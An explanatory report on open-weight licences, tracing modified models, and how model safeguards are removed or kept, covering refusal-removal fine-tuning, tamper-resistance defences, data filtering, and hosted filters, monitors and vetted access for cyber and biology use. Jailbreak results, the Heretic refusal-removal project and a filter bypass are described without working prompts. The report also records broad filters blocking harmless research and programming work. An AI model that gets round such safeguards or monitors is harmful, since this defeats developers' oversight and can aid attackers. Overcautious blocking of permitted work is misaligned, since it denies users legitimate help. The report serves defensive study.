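Moonshot AI's licence for K3 grants nearly the same permission as the MIT licence but adds two commercial conditions. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group has had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both conditions. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers K3's predecessor K2, released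 in July 2025, adds only the display rule to the standard MIT text.

### Who could enforce a licence, and against whom?

The company that issued the licence would normally have to enforce it, and it can only pursue people it can find, so the commercial conditions are the easiest to enforce. A company that sells access to K3 has to advertise it, and nearly every cloud platform that resells models is over the $20 million threshold, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of revenue in some commercial agreements, and that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. So at least some companies are treating the licence as binding.

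Hosts can add conditions too. Databricks, a US data company, forbids customers to use the Kimi models it hosts to build or train competing models. K3's licence contains no such ban, so a customer with enough hardware could avoid the ban by downloading the weights.

Bans on harmful uses are much harder to enforce. Meta forbids using Llama 4 to generate spam or fake reviews, but someone who does so on their own computer leaves no record that Meta could inspect. The victims generally can't enforce the licence because they are not parties to it, so they would have to rely on ordinary laws against fraud or harassment, which apply regardless of the licence. The bans may still influence companies that have legal departments, and they give a platform grounds for removing a model.

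Meta appears to have used its licence or its copyright in this way in 2026. The Heretic project, which makes a tool for removing models' refusals, said in May that it had received a legal notice on Meta's behalf and had removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* both rely on the project's own statement, so the exact legal claim is unclear. Heretic also set up a mirror in Germany and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider. The notice was effective because Heretic was identifiable and chose to comply, but it could not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

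### Are weights protected by copyright?

Neither the llama-dl dispute nor Heretic's removal of its models produced a court ruling on whether copyright protects model weights. A contract binds only those who agree to it, and somebody who gets a model from a torrent may never have accepted its licence. The developer has little to sue that person over unless the weights are under copyright, which binds everyone and would make the copying unauthorised even without a contract.

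In the United States, the case for copyright in model weights looks weak. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that a work needs some originality and that effort alone does not earn protection, so the cost of a training run is irrelevant. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a work must have a human author. That case concerned a machine-made image, but weights have a similar problem because an automated procedure sets every one of them.

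Some of the choices people make in selecting the training data, designing the network and steering the training may well be creative, and a developer could cite them to claim copyright in the weights. But copyright protects expression rather than methods, and nobody picks the billions of resulting numbers to express anything. Copyright much more clearly protects the code and documentation that come with a model. European law also has a separate right that protects investment in databases, though it is doubtful that a set of weights counts as one.

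A court could still enforce a licence as a contract against a company that had accepted it. This is probably enough for Moonshot, since large hosts want a good relationship with the developer anyway, but it would have been little use to Meta against thousands of anonymous downloaders.

### Recognising a model after people have changed it

To enforce a licence against a disguised copy, the developer first has to show that the copy came from its model. Most of the model family trees on Hugging Face depend on uploaders saying which model they started from. A modified model won't appear in the counts if its uploader leaves this out, or if it is never uploaded.

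Casper and colleagues describe two main ways to establish a model's origin without the uploader's help. The first is a watermark, a mark the developer adds deliberately. Some watermarks slightly bias the model's choice of words as it writes, but anyone who runs the model can switch off the code that does this. A more durable watermark has to be in the weights. The developer can train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise across the weights and test for it later.

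These marks do not reliably survive later changes to the model. Tests have found that quantising a model, fine-tuning it, merging it with another or pruning it (deleting some of its weights) can make current watermarks for identifying its output undetectable. Some patterns in the weights hold up much better, but a combination of changes can still defeat them. So can distillation, which is especially difficult to counter because it produces a new set of weights that never contained the original pattern.

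The other method, heritage inference, needs no mark. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately have unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a statistical test can detect that a fine-tuned model resembles its parent. Comparing two models this way takes little compute, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, with thousands of new models potentially arriving every day. The methods also work less well when a model combines several parents or when someone deliberately hides where it came from.

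A match could help Moonshot prove that a company was secretly selling K3 under another name. But many of these tests need the suspect model's weights, which a company hosting it privately would not hand over. Researchers have begun to develop tests that need only the model's answers. Even a perfect match would not reveal who made the copy or how many others exist.

Developers seem to make little use of these techniques for safety. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and six image and video generators, and none of it mentioned tracing the model after release. Some developers may have added marks without announcing them.

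## Do safeguards survive once anyone can change the model?

Most safeguards do not survive. Those placed around a model stay on the developer's servers when the weights are released, and users can usually undo those trained into the weights at little cost. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up much better in tests, but these were mainly on small models, and the method fails when the user supplies the missing information.

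### Filters and refusals

A company that hosts a model can run a filter alongside it, typically a smaller model that reads every request and answer and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The filter is not part of the main model's weights, so someone who downloads them has a filter only if they install one. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish filter models for their open-weight models, and a business with a public chatbot has good reason to use one to limit what its customers can do. But someone who wants harmful answers will leave it out. Casper and colleagues describe such tools as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

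A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in its weights, so it comes with the download. A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer then teaches it how to respond to people, including when to refuse. This makes a refusal the most likely reply to a dangerous request, but it removes little of the knowledge from pretraining. A user who trains the model a bit further can make refusals unlikely again, and the model will then answer using the knowledge it kept from pretraining.

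Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version of it to stop refusing requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the refusal rate to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. The original model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After some training in biology, the version without refusals beat the human expert score of roughly 20%.

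People outside the laboratories routinely remove models' safeguards. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose uploaders had deliberately done so. Hundreds of them were versions of gpt-oss, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Most people who want an unrestricted model can therefore download one that somebody else has already altered.

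Altering a model is also cheap. Retraining happens in steps, each a single adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more because it takes a cluster that few people own, but one well-equipped group could do it and share the result.

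Two tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that K3's size gives it little protection. Shortly before K3's weights became public, the British and US governments' AI institutes jointly evaluated its hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or carry out other offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

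A lack of skill held K3 back. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The institutes had switched off the US closed models' safeguards for this comparison, so the results show what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Even if a model refuses nearly all direct requests for harmful help, a determined user may still be able to get it. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they used a simple way around its refusals.

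### Training a model to resist retraining

If ordinary refusals are easy to remove, a developer could try to train the model in a way that makes them harder to remove. The best-known attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. During training, the developer's software simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model towards the harmful behaviour. It measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. It repeats this many times, and also trains the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful. The aim is a model in which a short period of retraining won't produce the harmful behaviour.

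Two later studies by other researchers found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, and that the models it protected wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which summarises both studies, left TAR out of its own experiments because the method was expensive and delicate to run.

O'Brien and colleagues used a different defence, circuit breaking, as their main point of comparison. It trains the model to respond to harmful text with internal activity unrelated to what that text used to produce, in effect scrambling how the model processes it. This worked well against some attacks, but the protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard unintentionally.

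Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. People who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack it, the best defences last several hundred training steps and many last only dozens. Part of this gap comes from the different units, because one step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples make 625 steps. The rest probably arises because researchers build each defence using a narrow range of simulated attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different attack or change its settings.

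Attackers can also use methods that a safeguard wasn't designed to stop. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that safeguards that suppress a behaviour but leave the harmful knowledge in the model remain vulnerable to attacks simpler than fine-tuning.

Researchers test defences with different attacks and different measures, so it is hard to say which defence is currently best. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of attack. New defences also keep appearing. Most "unlearning" methods try to remove something the model already knows, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) prepares the model before release so that it will be bad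 at learning a forbidden subject later, while its performance on everything else stays the same. Given how earlier defences fared, results from independent attackers will matter more than results from the people who designed it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data before training starts, so that the model never learns it and cannot output it. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most thorough public test of this. They trained several models of identical design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens, using filtered text for some of them.

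The filter looked for text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. It first flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of specialist words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strict version removed all of these, including many harmless ones. A milder version used a small language model to recheck documents in the last part of training, and restored about half of those the word list had flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

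To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public test of biology knowledge that is harmless but close to dangerous knowledge. Models can beat chance on this test without knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version that never shows the model the answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests did not drop.

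They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted relearning it, after more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

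Ten thousand steps is still fairly little training. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, and it used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset and test they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would take more expertise. This seems plausible for biological weapons, but the need for data would be much less of a barrier in a field where the material is easy to find.

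A more basic weakness of the method is that a model can use information in its prompt even if it learned nothing about the subject in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Anyone can supply text in a similar way by giving a downloaded model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this person could read the search results themselves, so the model may add little. But a model that can explain a difficult paper and apply it to someone's problem is more useful than the paper alone, and a stronger model will be better at this.

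Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, their models did not become consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can't work out precise scientific facts without the small share of documents that contain them, but it needs no special knowledge to be rude or obey a harmful request. They also tried teaching a model false facts about dangerous biology, but this did not work better than filtering and often raised the model's scores on the test.

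The effect of filtering appears to depend heavily on how much material the developer removes. OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is sensitive to such details, which developers rarely publish.

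Moonshot AI tried something similar on a far larger model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. Moonshot also trained a version that kept this material, and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
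| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts raised K3.1 Pro's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But they removed less than 10 of the 57 percentage points by which the uncut version had improved on K3. The rest of the improvement probably came from general training in programming, since exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing it. A developer who removed those skills too would have a model that is bad at coding.

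The cuts also came after pretraining. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so anything K3 learned about hacking in pretraining is still in the weights. The scores are for the model as released, before anyone trains it further. A user who wants the few points K3.1 Pro lacks can also download V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, which scored higher.

### Putting the risky knowledge in a removable part

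Filtering forces a developer to choose one version of the model. A vaccine laboratory might need the virology that the developer wants to keep from everyone else, and training a second full model for it would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM, for "gradient-routed auxiliary modules", to get both versions from one training run. The work is a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, a software and research company.

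Every layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of weights called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. If x is what comes into the layer, the combined output is:

core(x) + m₁ × block₁(x) + m₂ × block₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the block is on and 0 if it is off. The developer has to label the training text by subject. Ordinary text trains the core. Text about virology passes through both the core and the virology block. It always adjusts the virology block, but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the virology block. Deleting that block leaves a model similar to one trained on data with the virology filtered out.

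Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They scored a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicted text on that subject. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts the text only as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. GRAM came close to the results of real filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Producing five versions of the model by filtering took five times as much computing power.

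GRAM did better than filtering in a more realistic test, where half of the training text had no labels. Filtering treats unlabelled text as harmless, so the model learns from any virology in it. The filtered model scored 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a block has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts.

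A developer could use this to host the complete model for approved customers and publish the weights without the sensitive blocks. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, called the research promising for this purpose in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, but also said that guardrails on open weights are very difficult to apply. If a developer only wanted to publish a single restricted model, ordinary filtering would work nearly as well with less effort, though it handles missing labels less well.

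There is still little evidence that a GRAM model resists retraining. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. This reversed most of the effect of an ordinary unlearning method, while GRAM resisted the fine-tuning much better. But Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could partly recover the knowledge, as with filtered models.

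They also tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both filtering and GRAM suppressed the unwanted subjects more strongly in the larger ones. But K3 is 560 times larger than the largest of these, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far or whether post-training would blur the separation between the blocks. Some subjects may overlap too much to separate, and Moonshot's results suggest that hacking and programming do.

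### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Since no safeguard is reliable after release, a developer can assess how much harm the model could do without any. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They then took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They removed the model's refusals and trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

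They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's safety rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level in both fields.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three tests. It did much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight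 model matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss.

The hacking version improved very little. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions and tested it on harder, professional ones, where its gain was within the margin of error. It scored below o3 throughout. In simulated computer networks, which require a complete attack, every model including o3 scored zero unless it received hints. Further hacking training did not help much because most failures came from general faults, such as using time poorly or stopping too early.

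According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, and OpenAI released it. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, meaning that the release added little risk beyond what people could already do with existing models. Their judgment is more convincing because they retrained only gpt-oss, so the other open-weight models were probably capable of more than their scores showed.

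A test like this can prove that a model is dangerous if the attempt succeeds, but a failed attempt like this one shows only that the methods tried did not work. OpenAI's methods were better than those of almost anyone outside the leading laboratories, so the result was good evidence about what attackers could do in the months after release. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the weights stay available while methods improve. A user in 2026 can combine gpt-oss with better training techniques, better software for running agents and advice from stronger models.

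Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was small and left out whole areas, such as real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools and did not try to restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if every developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

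Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio's tests only partly address this objection, because OpenAI still decided what counted as acceptable. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

### What developers report doing

Such tests were still rare when Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026. They checked the documentation for ten language model families. Six mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data, two of them in three sentences or fewer, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only gpt-oss came with a test of what the model could do after hostile retraining.

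Casper and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to do this work. A defence costs money and may make the model slightly worse, and someone who tries hard enough will eventually get past it. Few developers since then have measured such a safeguard and published the result. Moonshot did so by comparing K3.1 Pro with and without its cuts. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a model launch.

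## How do companies control who uses a hosted model?

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but a hosted model's weights stay with the provider. Every request goes through the provider's computers, so the provider can check the user, the request and the answer, and can close the account of anyone it no longer trusts. More than a billion people use AI this way without having a copy of any model. These controls make misuse harder but do not prevent all of it, and they also block a lot of legitimate work.

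### One request, from account to answer

Suppose a security tester at a retailer finds a flaw in the company's payment system and wants Claude Fable 5.2 to write an exploit for it, to see how much damage an attacker could do. The tester first has to open an account and accept the terms of use. The terms let Anthropic close the account of a user who breaks them, but they don't prevent misuse. Payment links the account to a card or a company, and the price limits how much most people use. These checks do little to stop a well-organised group. Anthropic reports that those who copy advanced models' abilities often do it through thousands of fake accounts.

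Providers also restrict access by country. They list the countries they serve and can check a user's network address and billing details against the list. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, including China, in July 2024. But a company based in an unsupported country can open a subsidiary in a supported one. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore began refusing any company, wherever it operates, if firms based in an unsupported country own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. This excludes, for example, a Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Chinese firm.

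For some models, the provider also checks identity. In April 2025 OpenAI announced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its newest models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organisation. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the scheme verified organisations rather than individual users. If a verified company builds a chatbot on the API, OpenAI does not know who uses the chatbot, and the company has to police those users itself.

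A filter first checks the tester's request. If it detects a request for an exploit, an older model answers instead of Fable, and the tester sees a notice about the switch. The older model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the request gets past the filter, Fable may still refuse because of its training. Filters can also block a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

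Several layers stop more harmful requests than one, but the gain is smaller than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If the request filter, the model's refusals and the answer filter each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get past all three. In practice more would get through, because a request that seems innocent enough to get past one layer will often get past the others.

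The provider therefore keeps checking conversations after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, which Anthropic runs. Software adds a short instruction to the conversation that makes Claude assess whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm was involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, and it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest.

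Even a 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were harmful, the check would catch 78 of them and also flag 999 harmless ones, or about 13 false alarms for each real case. This is why the urgency score matters. The 78% may also overstate how much misuse the method catches, because it does not count misuse that the stronger classifier also missed.

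If a review confirms misuse, the company can suspend the account. The user may then try to open another one, which is much harder if the company has checked their identity.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic first controlled access to its most capable models by choosing who could use them. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking, to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, as Fortune (2026) reported. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. While planning to expand it, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did.

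By 9 June Anthropic had decided its safeguards were good enough, and it launched version 5 in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It offered Fable to everyone, with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on its answers. Glasswing partners got Mythos, without the cybersecurity filters. A host can give different people different abilities by changing the filters for each account, whereas a developer who publishes weights has to train separate models or use something like GRAM's removable blocks.

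The filters on Fable 5 were deliberately broad. At launch, Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including many that posed no danger. Many requests in these fields are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a researcher or an attacker. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of a live vaccine, which scientists can only develop by growing the pathogen it protects against.

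Anthropic then narrowed the filters in stages. In early August it rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, which cut biology questions going to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now usually ask Fable about symptoms or laboratory results. Version 5.1, released at the end of August, let Fable look for flaws in software but not write exploits for them. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

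Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early tests it blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Pogorelec. If this cybersecurity figure is comparable with the earlier one, cybersecurity blocks have fallen to about 16% of their summer level (0.4 × 0.4). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. But Fable still passes requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research to another model, so the retailer's tester would get an answer from Opus 4.8.

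### Who can get Mythos

The tester's other option is to have the retailer apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names two application routes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The cybersecurity route is much better documented. Until October it had a single level of access, which covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three levels, all of which include Mythos.

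| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
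| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both have to describe their security work.

The tester would need Red Team Access to write exploits. The retailer would have to prove it has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a scheme that has paid people for reporting flaws for at least a year. It would also have to name the testing team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can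 show recent work. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

Someone who stole an approved account could avoid vetting, so organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that identify their software to Anthropic, at least every seven days. Red Team applicants must also run background checks on staff. Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use Mythos for clients must apply again. No level permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

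Access for biology researchers came more slowly. In June Anthropic planned to admit a small number of them, and by the end of August it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. They get Mythos with safeguards adjusted for professional research, but the cybersecurity filters remain in place.

Some customers can also benefit from Mythos without being able to send it requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to turn a flaw into an attack. Any company on an Enterprise plan can use the product without going through the verification programme. This is an even narrower form of the structured access that Shevlane described, because users get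 only the results of one task. It suits routine scanning, but would not help the retailer's tester.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI has a similar scheme for cybersecurity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added levels for people who could prove they were defenders. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red.

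An individual who wants OpenAI's Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass a government ID check and use a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* also reports a know-your-customer check, similar to the one a bank runs on a new client. Organisations have a separate process, in which they tell OpenAI who they are and how they plan to use the models, and accept additional legal terms.

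Anthropic's levels mainly determine what kind of work a customer may do, while OpenAI's also determine which models have fewer restrictions. OpenAI gives Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but keeps the standard safeguards on Astra unless the customer has Red access. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security work. GPT-6 Cyber requires additional approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to that model only from approved network addresses. Approved users can still have requests refused or sent to a different model.

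OpenAI also gave an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI announced a smaller scheme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. The company offered selected institutions in the life sciences and biodefence a less restricted version of the model, and decided on applications case by case.

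### How well do the filters hold?

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. One outside tester sent Fable single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable complied with none of them, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

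The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic conceded that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a bypass that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, supply an exploit. Their report prompted a US government order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic said the bypass had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested the new safeguards and called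 them "extraordinarily strong".

The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon found. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But each attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice, so logging and suspension matter as much as the filter.

Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for version 5.1. That claim depends on how the company defines severity, and it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. In July, Anthropic was still working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks and define a universal jailbreak. Most of the favourable figures come from Anthropic or from testers it engaged, so they are probably better evidence about known attacks than about new ones.

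Criminals and spies misuse hosted models. Zhang and colleagues mention a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. They also report that since June 2026 the new check has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

When a host discovers a way to bypass a safeguard, it can repair the safeguard for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot.

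### What the controls cost users

Security researchers began complaining about Fable 5's filters soon after the model came out. The French site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that the filters often stopped harmless work, such as analysing code. The July filter against Amazon's bypass made this worse by flagging harmless requests more often during routine programming, as Anthropic acknowledged.

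Anthropic said in June that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies widely with the type of work, and a virologist may trigger the filters far more often than a novelist. The filters even affect scores on general programming tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so the gap probably comes mostly from tasks that the filters handed to Opus 4.8.

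Users also lose privacy. Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their requests or answers. From 9 June, it required 30 days' storage for Fable and Mythos because some attacks are visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

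Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected that the requirement made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic partly relaxed it when it launched version 5.1. The company is introducing a system in which customers store the data on cloud servers they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the filters still apply to these customers, and the company can withdraw the exemption.

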